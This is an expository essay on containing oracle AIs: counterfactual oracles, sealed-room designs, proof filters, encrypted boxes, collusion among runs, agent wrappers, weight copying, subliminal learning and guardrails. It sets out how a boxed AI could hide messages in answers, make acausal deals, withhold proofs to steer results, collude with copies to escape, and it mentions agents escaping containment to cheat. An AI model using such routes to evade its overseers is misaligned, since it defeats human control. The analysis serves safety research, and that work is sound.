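Asking for a number leaves the hostile AI less room for a message, but it could still offer the oracle a deal. Suppose that on Monday the oracle predicts a price for Wednesday, and that in the world where nobody reads the prediction, a hostile AI takes over on Tuesday. That AI can set Wednesday's price to match the prediction, so the oracle gets a perfect score for any answer the AI likes. The AI would want the last few digits to carry a message that leads people, in the worlds where they do read it, to build a hostile AI sooner.

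The AI would be giving something up in its own world to benefit an AI in a world that did not come about. Philosophers call this kind of choice *counterfactual mugging*, and not every way of making decisions recommends the sacrifice. Another participant in *Contest* noted that the danger depends on the hostile AI being willing to make it. The oracle only has to expect that the reward will arrive, which takes no exotic reasoning.

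Oracles that ran earlier can also make the deal. If the oracle's message would create a hostile AI on Monday evening, an oracle that ran on Sunday with a two-day forecast would have that AI within its forecast and could make the same deal. A chain of oracles with overlapping forecasts could pass a message back from far in the future, even though each one forecasts only two days ahead.

Operators can break the chain at any link. The participants in *Contest* agreed that whenever an oracle with a forecast of $N$ days has an erasure, its operators should stop using oracles for $N$ days and live on insurance money in the meantime. Since erasures are rare, operators would rarely have to stop. Very short forecasts also help, because the hostile AI would have to take over the world and arrange the reward within minutes.

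Another defence is to make later rewards count for less. The oracle predicts a quantity continuously for a year, and the weight of its reward halves every month. The operators cancel the whole reward if they shut the oracle down because a takeover looks likely. A hostile AI that seizes control after six months can influence less than 2% of the total reward. An oracle already earning at least half of the available reward would therefore lose by accepting a deal with that AI if the deal added even a 2% chance of cancellation.

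These measures are stronger than they look, because a chain of this kind needs a later hostile AI to start it. If none would ever have appeared, no AI would write the message. The exception is a pair of oracles that can make a deal with each other, and whether they would depends on how separate runs reason.

### The sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a system whose human operator reads every answer, but whose reward is settled before the operator can act on that answer. The system and the operator share a sealed room. The system displays a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information leaves the room while the door is closed, and the episode ends when the operator leaves.

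At step $j$ of an episode with steps numbered 0 to $m-1$, the system picks the action that gives the highest expected value of:

$$\sum_{k=j}^{m-1} r_k$$

The sum of rewards stops at the last step of the episode. The system cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all its reward for that episode, so power over the outside world cannot help it earn more. Cohen and colleagues argue that this would hold even for an omniscient system that knew how to take over.

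Unlike the laboratory's oracle, Cohen and colleagues' system learns from the full history of its episodes, but it seeks reward only in the current one. The design therefore keeps the system's memory while removing any aim beyond the current episode, whereas resetting is meant to remove both. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and the system learns from watching. Cohen and colleagues prove that these episodes become steadily rarer and that the system eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided that the true hypothesis is among those it considers. To meet that condition, it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. They describe the algorithm as not remotely tractable and offer it as a model for designs that people could build.

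The word "asymptotically" in the title matters because the system acts on its beliefs about how it earns reward, which become reliable only in the limit. Until then, it might wrongly believe that events outside could still raise its reward after the door opened, which would give it a reason to influence them. Cohen and colleagues choose the system's starting beliefs with this problem in mind and prove, under a further assumption, that it will *probably* become unambitious in the long run.

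The operator poses a harder problem. The operator decides the reward, so a system that could deceive or manipulate the operator into entering a reward of 1 at every step would do so. Cohen and colleagues include an operator because some tasks, such as proposing a promising research agenda, have no automatic test, and they do not count the operator as a safeguard. The system gains nothing from what the operator does after leaving, which makes it safer than an oracle that is trying to escape. But because the system is rewarded when the operator believes it, the operator may still leave with a false and dangerous idea.

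The room also limits what the operators can ask. An engineer can judge a proof or an argument without leaving the room, but a new alloy has to be tested in a furnace. The operators must then either put a furnace inside or open the door before the test and score the answer on how convincing it sounds.

### What training actually produces

Each of these designs specifies the oracle's reward, but a trained system may have learned a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training.

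Rubi and Johannes describe how this could happen to an oracle that learns from historical data. Its answers never influenced which question came next in training, so it would give the same answers there whether its goal was to make the present answer accurate, to give as many accurate answers as possible over its lifetime, or to make as few errors as possible in total. The last two are beyond-episode goals, and the oracle could have either without anyone having given it that goal. Once people act on its answers, an oracle that maximizes accurate answers has a reason to steer people towards asking a rapid stream of easy questions, even if that requires a wrong answer now. An oracle that minimizes errors would do best if nobody asked it anything again.

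The same gap affects predictions that take time to resolve. An oracle may aim to give the best estimate at the time, or it may aim to have been right. These aims lead to different behavior only if the oracle gets a chance to influence the outcome after making the prediction, which never happens in historical data. If it gets that chance, an oracle that aims to have been right will try to make its old prediction come true.

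Rubi and Johannes consider it plausible that training produces the narrow, episode-by-episode goal by default, but say nobody can guarantee it or test for it with current methods. Their one argument for optimism is that if training favours simpler solutions, it should favour the honest report. An oracle can report its honest estimate as soon as it has calculated it, but choosing the report that scores best after people react takes a further calculation, which brought no benefit in training.

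Random erasure also makes training harder. A Counterfactual Oracle should learn only from episodes in which its answer was erased, so if one answer in a hundred is erased, it needs a million questions to collect ten thousand training examples. A developer in a hurry would be tempted to train on historical data instead, and would lose the guarantee that the examples came from cases in which people would normally have read the answer.

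Much of the discussion in *Contest* argued that an oracle would behave in some way because that would earn it the most reward. One participant objected to this reasoning and asked instead for arguments that a system with the desired property exists among the candidates and that training will find it. Such arguments are still missing. The objection undermines the claim that a Counterfactual Oracle will be safe because safe behavior earns the most reward. It equally undermines the claim that a trained oracle will wait for a later chance to escape because waiting earns the most reward.

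### Eighty questions for a trillion symbols

The most ambitious attempt to make separate runs harmless is Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), which also shows most clearly what depends on the runs' goals. Christiano imagined a hostile genie in a bottle with a filter on the neck. The genie wants to destroy civilisation, but wants even more to avoid being destroyed. The owner can destroy it or release it into another world from which it can do no harm, and can summon as many new genies as necessary.

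The owner wants a proof of some theorem. Reading a complete proof from the genie would be dangerous, since even a valid proof might contain a threat or persuasion. So the genie shows its proof only to the filter, which checks it and reports "found" or "not found". The report always comes after exactly ten minutes, so its timing can't leak information. The genie is freed if it finds a proof and destroyed if it doesn't.

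The owner asks one genie for a proof of length 1, a new genie for a proof of length 2, and so on until one succeeds. The owner then asks whether there is a proof of that length beginning with 0, then whether there is one beginning with 1, and so on for each later digit. The result is the shortest proof the genies could find, or the first in numerical order if several are equally short, so no genie chose it. A genie cannot fake success, because the filter checks the proof. It can lie only by withholding a proof it has, and it dies if it does.

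This takes about two questions for every digit, but a much faster version takes only about 80 questions for a proof of a trillion symbols. The owner can find the right length by repeated halving, which takes about 40 questions because $2^{40}$ is about a trillion. There may be an enormous number of proofs of that length, so the owner adds random conditions that each rule out about half of them. If $N$ proofs exist, $k$ conditions leave about $N/2^k$, and another 40 questions are enough to find the $k$ that leaves only one. A last genie then sends the whole proof through the filter, which accepts only that proof.

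A genie can defeat this scheme by withholding a valid proof. Suppose there are two valid four-digit proofs, 0110, which is harmless, and 1011, which hides a message that would free a hostile AI. When the owner asks for a proof that begins with 0, the genie can stay silent and die. The search then moves on to proofs that begin with 1 and ends at 1011. Every later genie can tell the truth, so only one has to sacrifice itself.

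Christiano argued that no genie would make this sacrifice, because each cares about its own survival above everything else and nothing later genies could do would compensate it. He suggested giving a real AI a similar goal, such as having its reward button pressed before its punishment button, so that it has nothing left to gain once either button has been pressed.

His critics answered that the genies might commit themselves before they know who will have to die. If 80 genies agree that whichever of them gets the crucial question will keep quiet, each faces only a 1-in-80 risk of destruction and a 79-in-80 chance of sharing in the gains. With a loss $L$ from destruction and a gain $G$ from a share of the world, the agreement is worthwhile when:

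$$\frac{79}{80}\,G > \frac{1}{80}\,L$$

So $G$ has to be only a little more than 1% of $L$. This reply is strong if the AI has ordinary preferences, but it fails for the preferences Christiano specified, because a genie that ranks survival above any possible gain will not accept even a small risk of death. The scheme therefore depends on the AI having exactly that ranking, and on the ranking holding however cleverly the AI reasons about its position. Christiano gave an example of how it might not hold, in which an AI refrains from earning its reward because it suspects that it is only a simulation and that the real button will be pressed if and only if the simulated version holds back.

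He later added a note to the post: "This scheme doesn't work at all." In a comment he explained that he had learned a lot since writing it, and that the problem as he had stated it was too loosely defined to have a solution.

### Would separate runs coordinate?

The dispute over the genies is about whether systems that never communicate can act together. Two runs of the same program on the same kind of question will reach the same conclusion. A run that takes this into account may treat its choice as a choice for both, and pick the option that is best if both take it. Decision theorists call this *acausal* cooperation, because neither run influences the other. Ordinary causal reasoning suggests that the runs can't act together, and that each should look after itself, because the others' choices are already fixed whatever it does.

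Counterfactual Oracles could gain a lot from this. An oracle can earn reward only when its own answer is erased. If erasures are independent and occur 1% of the time, the other oracle's answer is still public in 99% of those episodes. Each oracle could hide in the last digits of its answer a design for an AI that would give the other its maximum reward. It would lose a little accuracy and receive the maximum reward if the other did the same. This is the exception to the rule that a hostile AI must already be coming, because the two oracles would create one.

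An oracle that reasons only about causes can still be led to give a hostile answer. If the other oracle has visibly committed itself to sending the hostile design, the AI built from that design can arrange for a hidden hostile answer to score best, and an oracle that treats the commitment as fixed will give that answer. A designer might instead have the oracle predict what everyone would do if they expected it to send a blank, and then choose its real answer on that basis. Nobody could then bargain with it, but its predictions would be wrong whenever others had correctly guessed its answer, and it would have a reason to remove this quirk if it could redesign itself.

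The engineer Eric Drexler thinks that researchers have given up on combinations of AI systems too easily. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he repeats an argument from his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence* that engineers can create conditions in which collusion is fragile. Collusion becomes harder as the number of systems grows, as their training and objectives differ more, and when a single defector can spoil the plan. It also becomes harder if the systems can exchange little information, make only one decision each, and don't know the circumstances they share. Drexler points out that good engineering favours these conditions anyway, because someone who wants reliable answers will ask several different systems for proposals and use others to find faults in them.

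The differences between them matter, because critics that fail together, like any other correlated safeguards, add little protection.

The standard reply is that twenty systems much cleverer than their operators will notice that they would all do better by cooperating, and will find a way to do it. They do not need similar goals to cooperate. Two AIs that want the universe for incompatible purposes would both rather remove the humans and toss a coin to decide which of them gets it than let the humans switch them both off. Only exactly opposite goals would rule out every such bargain, and nobody knows how to give trained systems goals that precise. Modern language models are also trained on much of the same text, so it may be hard to keep them ignorant of one another.

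Drexler's argument defeats the claim that collusion is inevitable, since one possible arrangement in which collusion fails is enough to refute it. The opponents' reply assumes that every system involved has long-range goals and understands its position, but a system that answers one narrow question without knowing who else is being asked may have neither. The argument doesn't show that a particular laboratory has built an arrangement that works, so an operator who relied on mutual suspicion among machines would want evidence about those machines.

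Drexler's conditions offer little reassurance about an oracle that behaves now and escapes later. It would be colluding with its own later runs, which have the same training, goals and job. Resetting the oracle stops these runs from communicating, but communication matters least between systems that can predict one another's actions from their own reasoning. A critic with a different history would protect the laboratory better, especially if it can expose a bad answer without help from other systems.

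## Running the same technology outside the box

The laboratory's lamps, locked room and ban on network connections restrict only one machine. The oracle's technology can reach other machines while the original stays in its room. Somebody may run the same weights or design elsewhere. A programmer may write software that acts on the oracle's answers, an engineer may build what an answer describes, and the laboratory may train its next model on the answers it has collected.

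### Copies of the weights

Christiano ran into this problem in 2010 while designing an unusually strict box. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* he proposed running a dangerous AI under *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer carry out a program without decrypting the program, its data or its output. Nobody without the secret key could tell the AI's execution from that of a harmless program, so the AI could not signal through the machine's heat or radio emissions. An automatic checker would test the output while it was still encrypted, and people would decrypt it only if it passed.

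A reader objected that an operator who holds the key might decrypt a rejected answer out of curiosity. Christiano agreed, and also conceded the larger problem that once somebody has designed a hostile AI, people can decide to run it on their own without a box. As a partial answer, he proposed destroying the original key and keeping a weakened one that can decrypt only outputs that have passed the test. No existing system offered such a key, but he was confident that cryptographers could devise one.

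Destroying the key would stop the curious operator, but not anyone who has an unencrypted copy of the AI or knows how to build it. Those people would have a good reason to skip the encryption, because it would slow the AI down. Christiano optimistically estimated that a program would run a couple of billion times slower under the cryptography of the time, so one second of ordinary computing would take more than sixty years. He thought better methods might reduce the slowdown to a factor of about a hundred.

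People can take a copy of the model out of curiosity, steal it, leak it or release it deliberately, all without any action by the oracle. An engineer might take the weights home to see how the model answers when its output isn't restricted. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so the laboratory may not notice. After an open release, nobody can recall the copies.

A copy run outside the laboratory would lose most of the protections described so far, because the lamps, the resets, the list of allowed answers and the Counterfactual Oracle's erasure lottery are all part of the laboratory's procedures. The copy would keep only what training had put into the weights, such as a habit of refusing dangerous requests or an interest limited to the current episode, and its new owner could change that too with further training.

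Copying a large model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte per parameter, the weights would fit on a 3-terabyte portable drive, but running the model at a useful speed takes many specialised chips. That rules out most curious individuals, but not companies, governments or well-funded criminals.

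Kimi K3.1 Pro is an *open-weight* model, meaning anybody can download its weights, so nobody needs to steal it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far such models trail the best closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

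Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on benchmarks with secret questions. All these figures compare released models, and as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a laboratory boxed a model about as capable as the best public ones, it could expect that anyone with enough chips would be able to run a similar model, without lamps, within a year and perhaps within three months.

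### Builders who never use a box

Some critics complain that the literature on containment covers only whether a box can hold an AI. One of them reviewed papers by Chalmers (2010), Yampolskiy (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), and Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), and found no discussion of what happens when a second group has the same technology and does not contain it. Readers could conclude that a secure box would make the outcome safe.

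A defender of the field replied that everyone who does useful work on oracles already takes the point for granted. In this view, catastrophe would follow if several organisations had an oracle for any length of time, so the question is whether a group that has the only oracle for six months can use it to make the world safe. The defender added that researchers rarely put this in print because it sounds like a request to let them run the world.

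This reply accepts the substance of the complaint. It makes the box a temporary safeguard, within a plan whose deadline depends on how long the group keeps its lead. Six months is about twice the current lag of the best open-weight model. A secret project might have a longer lead than the public figures suggest, but its members could not be sure, because rivals might have secret projects too.

Bengio makes the same objection about safe designs in general in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. Even if researchers knew how to build a safe superintelligent AI, it is unclear how they would prevent others from building a dangerous one. Once the method is public, one person who wants to do great harm could be enough to cause it. Bengio contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which require huge capital and expertise. The contrast is weaker while the most capable models are also expensive to train, but someone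 who downloads a trained model avoids that expense.

The objection refutes the claim that boxing solves the dangers of advanced AI. It is much weaker against a laboratory that claims only to have made its own machine less likely to cause harm, because the laboratory still has reason to guard that machine even if others are careless with theirs.

### From answers to actions

A *wrapper* is ordinary software that feeds inputs to a model and carries out the model's outputs. With a wrapper, a system that only answers questions can take actions without any change to the model.

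Suppose a programmer at the laboratory wants to book a meeting room and has a copy of the oracle that answers in sentences. A wrapper program sends the oracle the goal, a room for six people on Thursday afternoon, and a list of permitted actions: search the rooms, check a calendar, make a booking, or stop. It also sends a record of everything done so far, which is empty at first, and prompts the oracle for the next action. The oracle suggests searching for rooms that seat six. The wrapper runs the search, finds rooms B and D, adds the action and its result to the record, and prompts the oracle again. The oracle suggests checking room B, which is busy, and then room D, which is free. It then suggests booking room D and, finally, stopping.

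The model has answered five questions and done nothing else, and the programmer has a room. If $g$ is the goal, $h_t$ the record before step $t$, and $M$ the model, the action at each step is:

$$a_t = M(g, h_t)$$

The wrapper performs the action, observes a result $o_t$, and extends the record:

$$h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t)$$

$M$ stays the same throughout and needs no memory, because the wrapper includes the record with every question, so resetting the oracle after each answer does not stop the loop. Limiting its answers to yes or no only slows the loop. If a wrapper offers up to 1,000 possible actions at each step, it can find the oracle's choice with ten yes-or-no questions by repeatedly halving the list.

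Researchers and hobbyists developed this loop in public. *ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) had a language model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as searching Wikipedia, and added each result to the text before the model continued. Auto-GPT, an open-source program released in 2023, took a goal from the user and kept a language model working towards it through steps the model proposed. Bengio cited Auto-GPT as a demonstration that language models with little or no agency could become goal-driven systems.

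Early versions often failed, partly because errors compound over many steps. If a model chooses each step correctly 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a twenty-step task only 36% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 98% of the time. Greater accuracy therefore makes a model more useful both as an oracle and when run in a loop.

Language models in 2023 responded to a prompt and then stopped, and sceptics fairly observed that they showed no sign of wanting to change the world. People who had expected intelligence and agency to arrive together had reason to be surprised. But the wrapper keeps the model working by supplying the next prompt. As of 2026, developers train models specifically to work in such loops, and the leading products run in them for hours or days. The loops also bring risks. In September 2026, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating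 and coordinating?* that agents had recently escaped containment to cheat on their tasks.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, *affordances* (ways to affect the world), and *goal-directedness* (a preference for some outcomes over others). The oracle provides only the intelligence. The wrapper adds affordances through its list of permitted actions, and the goal in its prompt can serve as the preference. Even a model that has learned only to continue human text will work in the loop, because it writes what a person with that goal would probably have written next.

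### An answer that is a design

Operators can also get an agent by asking the oracle to write one. Christiano's encrypted box was meant to let its owner do this. The owner would ask the AI inside for the code of a second AI that a checker could certify as friendly, meaning it would act in people's interests. If the code passed, the box would destroy the first AI and run the second. Christiano regarded the friendliness test, rather than the encryption, as the weak point.

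One commenter on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* thought it very unlikely that people could certify an AI made by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a safe one themselves. The proof techniques the commenter had in mind start with a program written by people with good intentions and show that later changes preserve those intentions. They cannot show that a finished program from an untrustworthy source was written with good intentions. Christiano replied that the boxed AI could also write the proof, and that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. People would still need a formal language for stating what "friendly" means, and he admitted that creating one might be as hard as the original problem.

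Another commenter suggested asking for a textbook instead of a program, so that researchers could learn to build a safe AI and understand why it worked. Several generations of researchers might each write a new textbook for the next, in the hope of removing any manipulation in the original. Christiano objected that a text that could take over its reader's mind could also make the reader write an equally destructive text. Another participant described a less dramatic failure, in which the book teaches a flawed method and explains it so persuasively that no reader notices the flaw.

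*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises the same worry about code. An untrusted AI that helps people design its successor could propose a program with back doors they cannot detect.

Some kinds of design are easier for people to check than others. A basic wrapper might take fifty lines of code, or about 2,000 characters, so an oracle allowed to write a single page could give its operators the means to turn it into an agent. A programmer could read every line and find nothing hidden, because the danger lies in the model that the code calls. If the oracle instead supplies the weights of a new model, nobody can read trillions of numbers and tell what the model will do. A cautious operator could follow another suggestion from the discussion of Christiano's post and give the AI only subproblems whose solutions a secure procedure can verify, which would exclude most requests for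 a complete agent.

This can happen even if the oracle isn't hostile. If an engineer asks for the best way to run a furnace overnight without staff, the correct answer may be a program that monitors the temperature, orders gas and changes its own schedule.

### Answers as training data

After several years, the laboratory has a large file of vetted answers that would make good training material for its next model. Developers often train a *student* model to imitate the outputs of a stronger *teacher*, a technique called *distillation*. If every answer in the file is harmless, the student might seem certain to be harmless too.

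*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a student on the rest without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

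The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when Cloud and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with a Qwen model. They attribute this to shared starting weights, which make two models respond to training in related ways. Under suitable conditions, a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. Unlike a coded message, the effect does not require any intent on the teacher's part.

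Later experiments tested traits that matter more than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess game that a model could win only by hacking, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. They steered a teacher so that it tried to hack in every game, then trained students on number sequences it produced. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the hacking trait. In another experiment, a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, which had seen only numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. A student can therefore acquire a hidden rule about when to behave differently, and a model waiting for a chance to escape would be following a rule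 of this kind.

Other researchers found the effect fragile. Nief and colleagues saw it only with *LoRA*, a method that saves compute by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original weights alone. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In their best result for wolves with Qwen's standard opening instruction, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but it was only 12.9% when they left that instruction out of the test. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the original method worked in only one of four models and failed to transfer a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans.

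*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect was usually absent when training updated all the weights. However, methods that hold a student close to its starting point strengthened the effect. More data also strengthened it, so a laboratory with a long file of answers faces a greater risk. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer when training updated all the weights of a small model, so transfer does not require LoRA.

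Tang and colleagues also found transfer between different models, though it was much weaker. They counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student, and measured the increase in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
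| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction. A developer could therefore reduce the risk considerably by training its next model from a different base, but developers usually want to build on the model they already have.

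A file of true yes-or-no answers about alloys should be fairly safe to train on, because the answers would be the same whatever the oracle's traits were. Prose can reveal more about those traits because it leaves many choices open, and the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word reveal still more. In the chess experiment, the students learned from those probabilities as well as from the numbers the teacher chose. A laboratory that trains a successor on its own oracle has all of these probabilities, while an outsider who collects published answers usually has none.

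No one has yet passed on a goal of escaping in an experiment. Dubiński and colleagues used chess and French as substitutes because scheming and secret loyalties are hard to produce and measure reliably. Their results show that checking the content of training data is not enough to rule out such a transfer, but give little evidence of how likely it is. Checking the student directly may help. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify acquired traits from the changes that LoRA makes to the student, without access to the training data.

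### Scientist AI and the predictor without goals

An oracle with no goals would have nothing to pass on and no reason to escape. This is the idea behind Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI. Its *world model* generates theories that could explain the available data, and its *inference machine* estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over those theories. For a question $X$, a possible answer $Y$ and data $D$, the ideal estimate is:

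$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

The system weights each theory $T$ by how well it explains the data and how short it is. If two equally good theories give an alloy a 90% and a 10% chance of cracking, the system answers 50%. A system that used only one of them would give a confident answer that might be badly wrong.

Bengio and colleagues expect this design to be safe partly because each question has a single correct probability, so the system has no equally acceptable answers from which to choose the one with the most useful effect on the world. They also argue that training would disfavour a theory with a hidden agenda. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its initial weight, so ten bits of hidden instructions would reduce that weight by a factor of 1,024. The agenda would also use computation that could have gone into better predictions.

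They acknowledge that both arguments describe an ideal that a real network only approximates. Even the ideal fails when a question assumes something impossible, because its probability is then undefined and any answer satisfies the training objective. The system should therefore refuse such questions. They say more research is needed on hidden agendas.

They also describe how a user could turn the system into an agent. The user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and have other software carry out the answers. Feeding new observations into each question would make the combined system aware of its situation, although the predictor alone was designed not to be. This is the loop that booked the meeting room, and the user might create it without meaning to build anything dangerous.

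Bengio and colleagues' remedy is a *guardrail*, a second copy of Scientist AI that estimates the probability that a question or answer could cause harm and blocks it if that probability is too high. The guardrail has to be at least as capable as the system it guards. They even suggest that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with guardrails attached, would be a good starting point for building safe agents. But operators choose whether to run the guardrail, and someone who has copied the weights can leave it out. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures must be combined with laws and international treaties.

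In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal organisation that is developing the idea, with $40 million from philanthropic backers (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*, November 2026). Its recent work focuses on the guardrail. *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (Digital Journal, 2026) describes a formal safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for a non-agentic AI that monitors other companies' models and blocks harmful actions. Such a monitor could make existing agents safer wherever developers install it.

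Supporters of this approach can reply that a pure predictor lacks the goals that make reuse dangerous. This is a good reply to the worry about the previous section's scheming oracle, because a predictor that prefers no outcome has no reason to wait, to influence what happens to its copies, or to hide a flaw in a design. If researchers could verify that a system was such a predictor, they would rule out the danger that it plans its own release.

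The reply does not cover goals that come from outside the predictor. A wrapper can give a predictor the goal of emptying bank accounts as easily as the goal of booking a room, and more accurate predictions make the system better at both. Even a harmless goal can lead to harmful steps if the predictor correctly predicts that a capable agent would take them. Most of today's leading models are also not pure predictors, because their developers have trained them with rewards to pursue the goals users give them.

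## What a narrow channel costs in usefulness

Restricting an oracle to very little output makes it hard to misuse but also limits its usefulness. Operators who get too little out of it have a reason to let it output more, so the loss of usefulness matters for safety too. Yudkowsky wrote a short dialogue that follows this loss as the channel narrows to one bit. In it, Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob doubts that this would help.

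### From a chamber on the Moon to a single bit

Bob starts with what the AI is for. He expects that somebody will eventually build a hostile superintelligence, so a safe AI is valuable mainly if it can protect the world from the others. A genie that can act and build its own technology might manage this. Let $s$ be the chance that people build a design safely and $u$ the chance that it then protects the world. By Bob's reasoning, the oracle is the better project only if:

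$$s_{\text{oracle}} \times u_{\text{oracle}} > s_{\text{genie}} \times u_{\text{genie}}$$

If a genie has a 50% chance of being safe and, if safe, an 80% chance of protecting the world, it has a 40% chance of doing both. An oracle with a 60% chance of being safe but only a 10% chance of then protecting the world has a 6% chance of doing both. The operators could raise $u$, the chance that a safe oracle protects the world, by asking it for the code of a genie, but then they would have to solve the whole problem of building a safe genie.

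The result depends heavily on how dangerous genies are. If a genie has only a 5% chance of being safe, its product falls to 4%, and an oracle that is almost certainly safe scores higher once $u$ is just over 4%. The comparison also scores a useless oracle at zero, the same as a hostile genie, even though the useless oracle does no harm. That is fair if disaster is coming soon anyway, but not if people would have time to try something else.

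Alice responds by putting the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots and a single radio link. Bob objects that the AI's circuits also give off radio waves, which it might learn to control. She then runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. He says it could manipulate the people who read its answers. She proposes not telling it that people exist, and he replies that it could deduce a great deal from its own code. She limits its answers to a few bits, and when he points out that it could signal through their timing, she fixes the timing too.

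The channel is now about as narrow as the laboratory's two lamps, and Bob asks what anyone could do with it. Alice would ask which of two policies is more likely to get the world safely past the danger from AI. The answer would be extremely valuable, but nobody could check it, and a hostile AI might recommend the policy that favoured another hostile AI. Bob thinks it could coordinate with an AI that does not exist yet, but Alice disagrees.

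So Alice limits the AI to answers that can be checked. People choose a theorem in advance and state it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the axioms that most mathematicians accept as a foundation. The AI sends a proof to a verifier, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the verifier and anything the AI may have left inside it. Bob agrees that this complete system might work, but he says it is now useless.

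The question about policies and the question about a theorem both produce one bit, but the AI has much less freedom in how it answers the theorem question. As with Christiano's proof filter, it cannot fake a 1, but a 0 may mean only that it failed to find a proof or withheld one.

### What a checked answer is worth

Alice defends her oracle by suggesting that people ask it whether the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, is provable. Bob asks how the answer would save the world. He accepts that some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead if they had always had such an oracle. But he thinks his own field, the mathematics of AI safety, would be ahead by only a week or a month, because its researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems they need.

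On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which people and AI systems write mathematics precisely enough for a program to check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

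The check had much the same form as Alice's verifier. The statement was already in Mathlib, a mathematics library that human experts review, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several checking programs then accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes, or about 490 billion bits, whereas Alice's verifier would have output only a single bit, a 1.

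Mathematicians have so far learned little more than they would have from the 1. They know that the hypothesis is true but cannot yet say why. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero (2026), *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Knowing that the hypothesis is true is still very valuable, because number theorists have proved many results that assume it. They can also search the 17 million lines, which Alice's thermite would have destroyed, for new ideas.

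Checked proofs have also become common. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines. In 2026 Claude wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean.

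"Useless" is wrong, then, as a judgement of scientific value. But Bob had already agreed with Alice that mathematics would leap ahead. He asked whether such answers could protect the world from other AI systems, which a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not do.

Proofs about software might be more useful. Sarma and Hay argued in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) that oracles limited to mathematics could help prove that other parts of an AI system work correctly. They also thought such oracles would be easier to analyse than general question-answering systems, whose designs vary too much. Software with a proof of correctness is harder to attack, so a provability oracle could strengthen many of the world's defences. But somebody would have to state what each program should do, then persuade its owners to replace it.

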